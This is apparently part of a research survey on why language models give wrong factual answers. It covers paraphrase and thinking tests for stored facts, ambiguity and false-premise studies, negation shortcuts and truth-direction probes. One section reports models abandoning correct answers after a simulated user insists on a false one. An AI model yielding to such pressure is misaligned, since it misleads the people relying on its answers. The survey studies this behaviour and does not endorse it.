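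Asking every question six times takes a lot of compute, so Simhi and colleagues also tried to identify the type of error from a single answer. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the answer's last token to distinguish right answers, errors on known facts and errors from ignorance. The classifier was 60–70% accurate under snowballing and about 50% accurate under the milder preambles, compared with 33% for random guessing. When it had to separate only the two types of error, its accuracy was close to 80% in the best snowballing cases.

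That is too inaccurate to diagnose a single answer with confidence. The classifier might also be measuring how familiar the subject is, rather than whether the model has stored the particular fact, because questions that a model never gets right are probably about more obscure subjects.

A related classifier, which separated right answers from errors on known facts, worked fairly well across preambles. When trained on snowballing errors and tested on the Alice and Bob preamble, it lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy on average at a middle layer. The errors seem to share some feature regardless of which prompt caused them.

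Reusing a classifier on another model looks harder. For any two models, the trivia facts that both knew made up about 80% of the facts that at least one of them knew, and about 60% for Google searches. Their errors on facts they both knew overlapped by only 10–36%. Classifiers trained on a model's own errors also did better than those trained on a generic set of right and wrong answers. An operator would therefore have to repeat the six-attempt test for each model to get suitable training data.

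### One right answer under any wording

WACK always uses the same wording to decide whether a model knows a fact. Kim and colleagues also vary the wording. If the model answers correctly even once, they call its error a semantic illusion, which corresponds to a recall failure. If it never answers correctly, they call the error a confabulation, or "expressed uncertainty" if any of the answers expresses doubt. For finding missing facts, these last two labels should be treated as one.

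Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia questions and SimpleQA. They used AI to help write 30 paraphrases of each question, then combined these with three instructions and five generation settings for a total of 450 conditions. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Across generation settings, the wording of Llama's answers matched only 34% of the time, but the labels matched 85%.

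A paraphrase could give the answer away by accident. To check for this, Kim and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer *A* after a paraphrase *V* and after the original question *Q*:

Δ*I* = log *P*(*A* | *V*) − log *P*(*A* | *Q*)

The differences centred near zero both for questions the model sometimes got right and for questions it never got right. So hints in the paraphrases can't explain why the model gave right answers only in the first group.

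With ten paraphrases, 62% of errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues then added a fourth instruction letting the models say "I don't know". Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, but the share of questions that the models never got right only fell from 38% to 36%. Letting the models abstain changed how they behaved when they had no right answer, but revealed very little about which facts they had stored.

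They also re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original question, not the labels. The table shows average results for the methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty. "Without" and "with" refer to whether the labelling included the instruction allowing "I don't know".

| Label | Errors missed, without | Errors missed, with | Detected errors corrected, without | Detected errors corrected, with |
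|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 36% | 36% | 30% | 30% |
| Confabulation | 34% | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 23% | 31% | 0% | 0.4% |

The differences in detection are uncertain because the methods varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points for the share of errors missed. The difference in correction is much clearer. Of the 14 methods, only those that bring in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. Even these did better on semantic illusions, perhaps because the material they add often lacks the needed fact.

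Few researchers run such a test before deciding that a model needs more information. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on hallucination from five major conferences. About 15% concluded that correcting the errors required new knowledge, but most of these did not check whether rewording the question was enough.

### How often luck looks like knowledge

A rule that requires only one right answer can mistake a lucky guess for a stored fact. If each guess is right with probability *p*, the probability of at least one right answer in *n* independent tries is

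1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each independent try, the chance of at least one correct answer is 40% in ten tries and 79% in thirty. A 5% success rate is realistic for some questions. Şenol and colleagues' models gave correct, unqualified answers to 4.8% of questions about events after their training cutoff.

The risk of a lucky guess depends on how many answers are plausible. Someone who guesses a birthday at random has an 8% chance of getting it right within thirty tries. In WACK, Mistral correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under one prompt but placed it in the Pacific under another. A model that picked one of the five oceans at random each time would have an 89% chance of naming the right one at least once in ten tries.

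The number of right answers is therefore more informative than whether there was one. Kim and colleagues found that, for the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered about five of the 30 paraphrases correctly (17%) and Llama about four (13%). The next table compares a stored fact that the model retrieves on 15% of tries with a missing fact that it guesses correctly on 5%.

| Result | Probability if the fact is stored | Probability if it is missing | What the result favours |
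|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right in 10 | 80% | 40% | Stored, 2 to 1 |
| At least one right in 30 | 99% | 79% | Stored, 1.3 to 1 |
| At least four right in 30 | 68% | 6% | Stored, 11 to 1 |
| None right in 30 | 0.8% | 21% | Missing, 28 to 1 |

As the number of tries grows, a single right answer becomes weaker evidence of knowledge, since almost any question would produce one by luck, while getting none becomes stronger evidence of ignorance. Requiring four right answers in thirty would rule out most lucky successes, but it would also miss about a third of the stored facts in this example.

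Real tries are not independent, because paraphrases often lead to the same guess. This leaves fewer chances to guess right by luck, but also fewer chances to retrieve a stored fact. The results also depend on the assumed rates. A model that has narrowed the answer to six or seven candidates would guess right about 15% of the time, and its results would look just like those for the stored fact in the table. Asking about events after the training cutoff, with the same number of paraphrases per question, would give a better estimate of luck because the weights can't hold those answers.

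Luck may explain part of the disagreement over Llama-3.1-8B. Under WACK's six-attempt test, 81–91% of the model's errors on trivia questions count as ignorance, depending on the preamble. Kim and colleagues' figure is 38%, but their test gave the model many more chances to be right, through luck or real recall. The two studies also used different questions, and WACK leaves out the middle group. The studies don't report enough to work out how much each difference contributes.

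### Using the source passage as the prompt

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use two standards, a lenient one for whether a model has stored a fact and a strict one for whether it knows it. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models. For each question *q*, a model gave eight answers at a temperature of 1, and another model graded them. The question's score is the share of right answers among those that the grader could mark as right or wrong:

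*g*(*q*) = right / (right + wrong)

A model "encodes" a fact if *g*(*q*) exceeds 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that contain the source passage. It "knows" the fact if *g*(*q*) exceeds 0.5 for each of four ordinary questions without the passage.

One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who founded the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The first encoding prompt is the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before his name. The second gives the same passage but ends in a question. Two of the four ordinary questions are direct and ask for the bassist, and the other two are reverse and ask which band Paterson formed.

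The models answered the ordinary questions both with and without "thinking", which is generating intermediate text before answering. Calderon and colleagues switched thinking off for the encoding prompts so that a model couldn't work out a fact it hadn't stored. They used the combined results to sort facts into profiles, shown here for six of the models.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not known even with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, known without thinking |
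|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 11% | 15% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 12% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 20% | 10% | 66% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14% | 19% | 20% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 32% | 9% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85% | 13% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The "not encoded" column omits the few facts that a model failed to encode but could answer with thinking, at most 3% for any model. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro still failed the strict standard on about 26% of all facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 did so on about 34%. Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but a larger share of their remaining errors were recall failures.

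A fact counts as "not known" if the model fails any one of the four questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Many of its recall failures therefore involve facts that it can give in only one direction.

Recall failures were also more common for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63% of the obscure ones and 85% of the popular ones without thinking. An error about an obscure subject is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it may seem, at least in a large model and for facts on Wikipedia.

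Reverse questions support the same interpretation. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, the models did at least about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. Evidently they could pick out answers that they often failed to produce. Eliminating implausible options may have helped, but it could account for the whole difference only if it helped more with reverse questions than with direct ones.

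Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational versions of their questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. But in Kim and colleagues' study, most wrong answers became right under at least one paraphrase. The two findings are compatible, because the overall score stays the same if a new wording turns as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Kim and colleagues also tried many more wordings, and only looked at questions whose first answer was wrong.

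### Thinking as a way to recover facts

Letting a model think changes neither its weights nor the question, so a fact that it gives only after thinking was probably stored but hard to recall. In models trained to use thinking, it produced correct answers for 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and for at most about 20% of the facts that they had not encoded.

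Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps. It might produce more varied answers, so that more are correct by luck, it might let the model infer the fact from other facts, or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself. The first fits poorly because, in the models trained to think, thinking also made right answers more consistent across the eight attempts, and extra variety would have made them less consistent. The benefit depends on whether the model has encoded the fact, which favours retrieval over inference, although a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

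By contrast, when the researchers simply instructed Gemma models to reason step by step, the models became more likely to give at least one right answer in eight but less likely to be right consistently. Luck would produce the same pattern, so a single right answer after such a prompt is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for obscure subjects and 11 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. A model that fails without thinking may still have the fact stored, so a test for missing facts should include attempts with thinking where the model supports it.

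### Could the model infer the fact from the passage?

The case for widespread recall failure depends on whether completing a passage requires a stored fact. The passages average 116 words and never contain the answer, but they can narrow it down. The passage about the band Love and Money names the other three founders, which rules them out, and gives the band's city and the year it formed. A model with broad knowledge of Scottish music might reach Paterson's name from these clues without having stored this fact about him.

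To guard against lucky guesses, Calderon and colleagues used a language model to choose facts that the passage would not make easy to guess, and they required most of the tested model's answers to be right. A model that guessed independently each time, with a 5% chance of being right, would get at least five of eight answers right only about once in 65,000 questions. But a majority rule does little to catch a guess that the model repeats. If a model always guesses the same plausible name, and that name is right for 5% of questions, it will pass the test on those questions every time.

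The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 1B, completed only 14% of the facts, so the passages rarely reveal the answer by themselves. Larger models can combine the clues with much more background knowledge, so they could infer a larger share. Passages about events after the training cutoff would again be a good control.

For these reasons, passing the encoding test is weaker evidence of a stored fact than answering a reworded question without clues, though the test can find facts that ordinary questions miss. Its high scores apply only to the kind of facts in the benchmark, which appear on Wikipedia and do not change over time. They are little evidence that a model knows a private person's birthday or who coaches PSG this year.

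### The conversation as part of the test

Earlier messages can keep a model from giving an answer that it gives readily in a new conversation. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) first required a model to correctly answer a question and a paraphrase of it. For up to four turns, a simulated user then contradicted the answer and insisted on a particular false one. As soon as the model accepted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it in several ways.

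Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer on 96% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. In a controlled comparison of 46 such cases, it answered correctly 16 times when the whole conversation remained in the prompt, and 42 times when the researchers replaced the conversation with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The final question was the same each time, so the difference came from the conversation history.

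The effect varied between models. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted the false answer almost as often, on 93% of its questions, but gave the right answer every time it was asked again in the same conversation. The controlled comparisons for the DeepSeek and Qwen models showed no statistically reliable benefit from removing the conversation history.

Dutta and colleagues also found that the rate of false answers varied substantially between twelve ways of phrasing the user's contradiction. Rewording the question afterwards had less effect. Llama answered correctly in 24 of 47 cases with the original wording and 29 of 47 with a new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

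The requirement of two right answers under different wordings makes a lucky guess less likely to count as knowledge. Re-asking should also take place in a new conversation. Testing Llama only in the conversation where it gave in would have made most of these facts seem missing.

### What it means if the right answer never appears

Failure under every tested condition is good evidence of ignorance only if the conditions gave a stored fact a fair chance to appear. If a model retrieves a fact on 15% of attempts, six independent attempts will all miss it 38% of the time. Strict grading can also hide stored knowledge. WACK looks for an exact match in the first five tokens, so it can mark a right answer as wrong if the model words it differently or gives it later.

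A model may store some facts that it can't give in response to any ordinary question. For 12% of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 could complete the source passage but failed at least one ordinary question, even with thinking. Kim and colleagues found that methods that act on a model's internal states corrected a few errors that no paraphrase had fixed. However, one of these methods chooses from a list of possible answers, so the right answer may have come from the list. Other researchers have decoded right answers from a model's hidden states when its output was wrong.

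Re-asking a question can correctly show that a model lacks the answer but still miss part of the cause of its error. For example, if Llama-2 failed thirty times to name PSG's 2026 coach, those failures would not show whether it had also ignored the year in the question.

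## Testing whether the model understood the question

A model that fails every rewording of a question may not know the fact, or it may have misunderstood the question each time. To find out which, an evaluator has to test the model's understanding of the question separately from its knowledge of the answer. "Misreading" covers several problems, and a test that suits one may miss another.

Some questions have more than one reasonable reading. "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two right answers, because Robert Borden held the office until July, when Arthur Meighen took over. A model that names Borden is wrong only if the asker meant the second half of the year.

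Other questions contain a false premise. The question used to show the Moses illusion, for example, puts Moses on Noah's ark. Such a question has no right answer as worded, so a good reply has to correct the premise.

A model can also ignore part of a clear question. If it completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog", its output is the same as if "not" were missing.

### Separating the reading from the answer

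Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, measured reading and answering in separate runs of the same model. In one run, the model sees a question and picks the task that the question sets. The options are the intended task, a similar but different task, and "none of these". If a question calls for a particular thing, for example, the wrong task might be to give its category. In the other run, the model answers the question without seeing the options. Two variables record the results:

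*Y*ᴵ = 1 if the model picks anything other than the intended task, and 0 otherwise

*Y*ᴬ = 1 if its answer scores below the pass mark, and 0 otherwise

The letters stand for interpretation and action. Yang and colleagues asked five open models 6,629 factual questions from six datasets. An answer passed if it contained an accepted form of the right answer. They repeated the task-picking run six times with different wordings and orders of the options.

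| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the intended task | 39% | 56.4% |
| Picked something else | 1.4% | 3% |

At face value, misreading contributed to only about 5% of the wrong answers. The misreading rate ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron-3 Nano, but the multiple-choice format explains most of Nemotron's figure. Nemotron chose wrongly 24.5% of the time when the intended task was the last option, but only 3–5% of the time when it was first or second. Excluding trials where the intended task was last, the rates ranged from 1.45% for Qwen3.6 to 5.50% for Mistral Small 3.2.

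A harder problem is that a model may not read the question the same way in both runs. The models answered 32% of the misread cases correctly. If they had misread the question in both runs, nearly all of their answers should have been wrong, because a thing's category would rarely be accepted as its name. On five of the six datasets, the rate of wrong answers after a misreading was within 5 percentage points of the rate after a correct reading. On the trivia dataset FreebaseQA, the models answered 72% of misread cases correctly, against about 76% of the others. Many of the recorded misreadings were therefore probably slips that the model made when choosing an option and didn't repeat when answering the question.

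Conversely, a model may answer the wrong task but still pick the right one from the options, because the options draw attention to a distinction it might miss when it sees only the question. The 56.4% shows how often models failed although they could identify the task, but it doesn't establish that they understood the task while answering.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues gives better evidence on this point. A language model wrote clearer versions of 1,579 other questions, usually by adding a line such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." Misreading fell from 4.16% to 2.31%, but wrong answers fell only from 59.3% to 58.3%. A general instruction to improve clarity reduced misreading only to 3.85%, yet wrong answers fell about as much, to 58.2%. Confusion about what kind of answer was wanted evidently caused few of the errors.

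These results apply only to the misreadings that the options describe. A model that ignored the year in the question about PSG could still identify the task as naming a coach, and the test would count that as a correct reading. To catch the mistake, the options would have to include naming the club's coach in a different year.

### The clarification test

A model's answers may vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge. To tell which, the clarification test makes the question more specific and samples new answers. If the new answers agree, ambiguity caused the variation. If they still vary, the model probably has no stable answer.

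One can express the test by splitting the entropy of the answers, the same measure of spread that semantic entropy applies to groups of answers with the same meaning:

*H*(*A*) = [*H*(*A*) − Σ *P*(*r*) *H*(*A* | *r*)] + Σ *P*(*r*) *H*(*A* | *r*)

*H*(*A*) is the entropy of the answers to the original question. The sums run over its readings *r*, *P*(*r*) is how often the model adopts each reading, and *H*(*A* | *r*) is the entropy that remains when a clarification fixes the reading. The term in brackets is the between-readings part, which is due to ambiguity, and the last term is the within-readings part, which remains after clarification.

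Suppose a model answers the question about Canada with "Borden" half the time and "Meighen" half the time. The total entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever causes the split. The table shows three ways the split could arise, assuming that any different readings of the question are equally likely.

| What the model does | Total | Between readings | Within readings | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
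| Always says "Borden" for January 1920 and "Meighen" for December | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | Ambiguous question |
| Has one reading in mind and guesses between the two names | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | No stable answer |
| Has two readings and guesses between two different names for each | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Both |

A more specific question would help in the case in the first row, and supplying the missing fact would help in the second. Repeating the original question can't distinguish the two cases, no matter how many answers one collects.

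The split depends on the quality of the clarifications. If someone "clarifies" the question about PSG's coach in 2026 by writing versions for 2017 and 2019, the answers may well differ between the versions, and the between-readings part will suggest an ambiguity that the original question didn't have. A clarification can also give away the answer, and then the entropy falls because the model has received a fact. Nobody can observe how often a model adopts each reading, so *P*(*r*) has to be an assumption.

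In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier method by Hou and colleagues (2023) that separates the sources of uncertainty by generating several clarified versions of a question. Nan, He and colleagues instead try to infer the source from the original answers alone. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers had an entropy above 0.89. They then used a second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, to attribute the disagreement among the ten answers to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both.

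The content of the answers can show how the model understood the question. In the Canadian case, the model sometimes named Meighen and mentioned that he took office in July, and other times named Borden and mentioned that he served until July. It evidently knew the facts but interpreted "in 1920" differently from one answer to another.

Nan and colleagues checked the labels by clarifying the questions and measuring how much the entropy fell. AmbigQA contains real search questions, many of them ambiguous, and OpenBookQA contains school science questions.

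| Dataset and model | Fall when labelled ambiguous | Fall when labelled both | Fall when labelled a knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order is as expected in every row, so the labels carry some information. But clarification also reduced the entropy substantially for supposed knowledge gaps, and in the last row the labels made almost no difference. Part of the general fall is probably due to selection, because the study kept questions whose ten answers happened to disagree a lot, and ten fresh answers to the same questions would tend to disagree less. The averages are too close together to reliably identify the cause for a single question, and Nan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true labels to measure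 accuracy against.

When o1-mini diagnosed a knowledge gap, it also named the missing fact or concept. The researchers tested these diagnoses on university-level physics and chemistry questions by searching the web for the concept and adding a passage about it to the prompt. On the questions where its answers had varied most, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72% in physics and from 37% to 74% in chemistry, but Llama 3 8B gained only 5–6 percentage points. In a manual review of 40 questions, 23 answers were still wrong with the passage in the prompt, usually because of faulty logic or an error in a long calculation. o1-mini had diagnosed one of these as a gap in "Stoichiometric Calculations in Acid-Base Reactions". That was the topic of the error, but the model may have had the relevant knowledge and applied it incorrectly.

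### Ambiguity that the model detects but doesn't mention

A signal of ambiguity in a model's hidden states could help identify which questions need clarifying, so that not every question has to be clarified. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for such a signal in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a question at layer 14 and trained a linear probe to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The probe was 91–97% accurate on two datasets.

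To find the few neurons (coordinates of the hidden-state vector) that contributed most, they then ranked them by their weight in the probe, added random noise to the top ones, and watched for a sharp drop in accuracy. Adding noise to a single neuron caused this drop in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B required three. The same neurons ranked highest on both datasets, and probes that used only these neurons did nearly as well as probes on the whole vector.

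Shifting only these neurons also changed how each model responded to ambiguous questions it had previously answered directly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Llama then asked for clarification or declined to answer on 50–52% of the questions, Mistral on 18–24% and Gemma on 12–13%. Shifting the whole vector produced these responses on 54–93% of the questions.

The probe may be measuring something simpler than ambiguity, such as a question's length or level of detail. Each clear question was an ambiguous one rewritten with a detail added, such as "NBA" before "All-Star game", so the clear questions were generally longer and more specific. Length is a particular concern because the probe uses averages over tokens. If a neuron always has a very large value at the first token, its average will mostly depend on how many tokens follow. The probes also classified 89–99% of 1,000 ordinary trivia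 questions as clear, but trivia questions tend to be long and detailed too. A better test would compare ambiguous and clear questions of the same length. The steering results show that these neurons affect whether a model answers, but not what they represent.

When asked, models can also judge in words whether a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA. Most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions. When the task was simply to answer, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude models included clarifying questions most often, but in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

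Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt raised the models' average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but the models asked clarifying questions even less often. The passages also made them more likely to judge a question clear, whether or not it was.

The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because most models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 instead tended to label ambiguous questions clear. It classified roughly 90% of clear questions correctly but only 15–27% of ambiguous ones, for an average of 53–59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Still, a direct answer is poor evidence that a model found only one reading, unless a separate system decides when to ask the user. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers because human raters find them helpful. This is plausible and resembles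 the argument that grading rewards guessing, but they did not test it.

### False premises

Clarification doesn't help with a question like the one about Moses, which has only one reading. Answering it correctly depends on whether the model knows that the premise is false and uses that knowledge. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the problem, used only facts that the model had already given correctly. For example, if Llama-2 could say that Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, the researchers asked it why he had won the prize in 1920. They counted a reply as correct if it contained the true detail, here the year 1921.

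On questions about films, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 was correct 47% of the time and the 13-billion version 24%. On questions about prizes, the figures were 14% and 5%. Ignorance can't explain the wrong answers, since both models had produced the facts when asked directly.

The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat. "For explaining the photoelectric effect" is the right reason for the prize Einstein did win, but it would count as an error because it doesn't mention 1921. Silently correcting a question in this way is less serious than inventing a reason for a prize he never won, but both get the same score.

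To find where the false detail interfered with recall, Yuan and colleagues examined individual attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move information between tokens. They used a form of patching with three runs:

1. They ran the original question and stored the output of every head.
2. They replaced the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX" and stored the outputs again.
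3. They ran the original question once more, took one head's output from the placeholder run, and held all the other heads at their original values.

The head's influence is the resulting change in the model's score for the true detail. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the network, had far more influence than the rest. They attended mainly to nearby words, so they did little to connect the false detail with the subject of the question.

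Switching off five of these heads at the false detail raised the smaller model's accuracy from 47% to 78% on films and from 14% to 39% on prizes. Switching off random heads had no such effect. Heads chosen using the prize questions worked almost as well on the film questions, so they seem to have a fairly general role, at least in this model.

This is good evidence that the false detail blocked the use of a stored fact, so the error is a recall failure as well as a misreading. But the method does little to help diagnose a new error, because someone must already know which detail is false before switching off the heads there.

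Yuan and colleagues also report that uncertainty predicts these errors well, with an AUROC above 0.9 for the larger model. However, the best-performing measure grouped all the correct answers together and put each incorrect answer in its own group. Because this requires marking the answers first, the result doesn't show that uncertainty would reveal a false premise in practice.

### Words that make too little difference

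Negation is a simple way to test whether a model uses every word of a clear question, because adding "not" should change the answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 648 pairs of prompts that differed only by a word such as "not". They checked which of two answers the model favoured for each prompt, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model family | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | With "not", after restricting late attention |
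|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95% | 51% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 | 94% | 58% | 65% |
| Qwen3 | 92% | 56% | 64% |
| Gemma-2 | 97% | 50% | 66% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96% | 45% | 66% |
| OLMo-2 | 96% | 54% | 69% |

In 95–98% of pairs, adding "not" shifted the models' preference towards the right answer, so they had not missed the word altogether. But the shift was often too small to change which answer they ranked highest.

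Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to "shortcut" attention heads in the middle and later layers, which promote words associated with the named concept, such as "frog" for "amphibian". To disable these heads, they restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that the last token could attend only to itself and the first token. This produced the improvement in the last column of the table. They chose the best layer for each model using the same questions, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. About a third of the answers were still wrong, possibly for other reasons, including ignorance.

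They also found signs that the models had worked out the meaning of the negated phrase before the shortcut heads interfered. At a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". In more than 80% of the examples, a fitting word was among the top ten words in at least one of nine layers. That allows up to 90 chances for a match, so the experiments that disabled attention are stronger evidence. Disabling it made answers to negated prompts worse around layer 14 but better around layer 17.

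When a model answers as if the word "not" were missing from the question, its hidden states suggest that in many cases it processed the word correctly, but a strong association then overrode it. The output alone would suggest that the model had overlooked the word. These errors are misreadings by the definition used here, because the model answered a different question from the one asked, but they are also driven by association.

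*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) looked for similar errors in larger models, using questions whose details conflict with the answer that familiar associations favour. Each of the 2,925 questions gave a description that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In the paper's example, a model asked whether a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi may still choose Einstein.

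They also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist, to check whether the model knew it.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices where it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 11% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 24% | 61% |
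| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37% | 55% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may be misleading. In most settings, the model knew both facts in about half or more of the cases where it made an error. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the models made almost no errors, and none at all in six of the eight settings tested. They could follow the description when given the facts, so their difficulty was in recalling the facts and applying them together. Many of these errors were therefore closer to recall failures than to misreadings.

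Another part of the test needs no specialist knowledge, so it isolates misreading better. For example, one question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, although the short distance suggests walking. On 500 such everyday choices, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error by how often associations occur in training. Let π(*s*) be the frequency of the shortcut association and π(*c*) that of the correct one. Under their assumptions,

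*P*(shortcut answer) / *P*(correct answer) ≳ [π(*s*) / π(*c*)] · [*P*(shortcut answer | *s*) / *P*(correct answer | *c*)]

If the model has learned the shortcut from many more examples, it will prefer the shortcut answer. But the derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations. That comes close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive detail, which is the behaviour the derivation is meant to explain. Hu and colleagues also couldn't measure the training frequencies, so they used fame as a rough substitute. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. A general preference for famous names therefore isn't the cause, but a link between a name and a particular achievement still could be.

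### Confident misreadings

These errors are hard to detect from the model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues tried several detectors on the scientist questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 overall and 0.52 on the questions where the model knew both facts, barely better than guessing. Three detectors based on hidden states scored between 0.57 and 0.66. A method that checked the answers against the scientists' full profiles reached 0.99, but it needs the relevant facts in advance and shows only that an answer is wrong.

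Tests for misreading have similar trouble when a model misreads a question the same way every time. Nan and colleagues' procedure discards the question at the outset because the answers agree. In the entropy split, both parts are zero if the model gives the same answer to every clarified version. A probe for ambiguity should correctly report that a question containing "not" is clear, even if the model overlooks the "not". Yang and colleagues' test can also miss the error, because the list of options may alert the model to the distinction it overlooks when answering.

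Changing the detail that determines the answer is more promising, since it doesn't depend on the model being uncertain. If a model gives the same answer with and without "not", the word has had too little effect. But the tester has to guess which detail had too little effect, and the model must have learned the answers to both versions. Changing the year in the PSG question to 2026, for example, won't work if the model hasn't learned who coached the team that year, because it might answer "Tuchel" even if it had processed the year correctly.

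## Truth directions in the hidden states

A confident false answer can look just like a correct one, but the model's hidden states may differ between the two. Many researchers have looked for a truth direction, a direction in hidden-state space that separates true statements from false ones. If one direction did this reliably, an overseer could use it to check an answer while the model was producing it, without sampling more answers or guessing which word of the question had too little effect.

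### Finding a direction

The usual method starts with simple statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The researcher runs each statement through the model and records the hidden state at its last token, at a chosen layer. The simplest truth direction is the difference between the two group averages:

*d* = *μ*(true) − *μ*(false)

The score of a new hidden state *h* is the dot product *d*·*h*, and a natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the averages. The main alternative is a logistic probe. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probability that a statement is true is

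*P*(true | *h*) = σ(*w*·(*h* − *μ*)), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *μ* is the average of all the training states, and the weights *w* give the truth direction.

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose two true statements have the states (3, 2) and (5, 4), and two false ones have (1, 3) and (3, 5). The averages are (4, 3) and (2, 4), so their difference is *d* = (2, −1). Both groups are spread along the same diagonal. The difference of means doesn't account for this spread, but a lightly regularised logistic probe does, so its direction is roughly (1, −1).

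| Statement | Hidden state | Score along (2, −1), threshold 2.5 | Score along (1, −1), threshold −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| True | (5, 4) | 6 | 1 |
| False | (1, 3) | −1 | −2 |
| False | (3, 5) | 1 | −2 |
| New | (1, 1) | 1, so "false" | 0, so "true" |

Both directions classify all four training statements correctly, but they classify the new one differently. Accuracy on the training data therefore doesn't determine how a direction will classify other statements.

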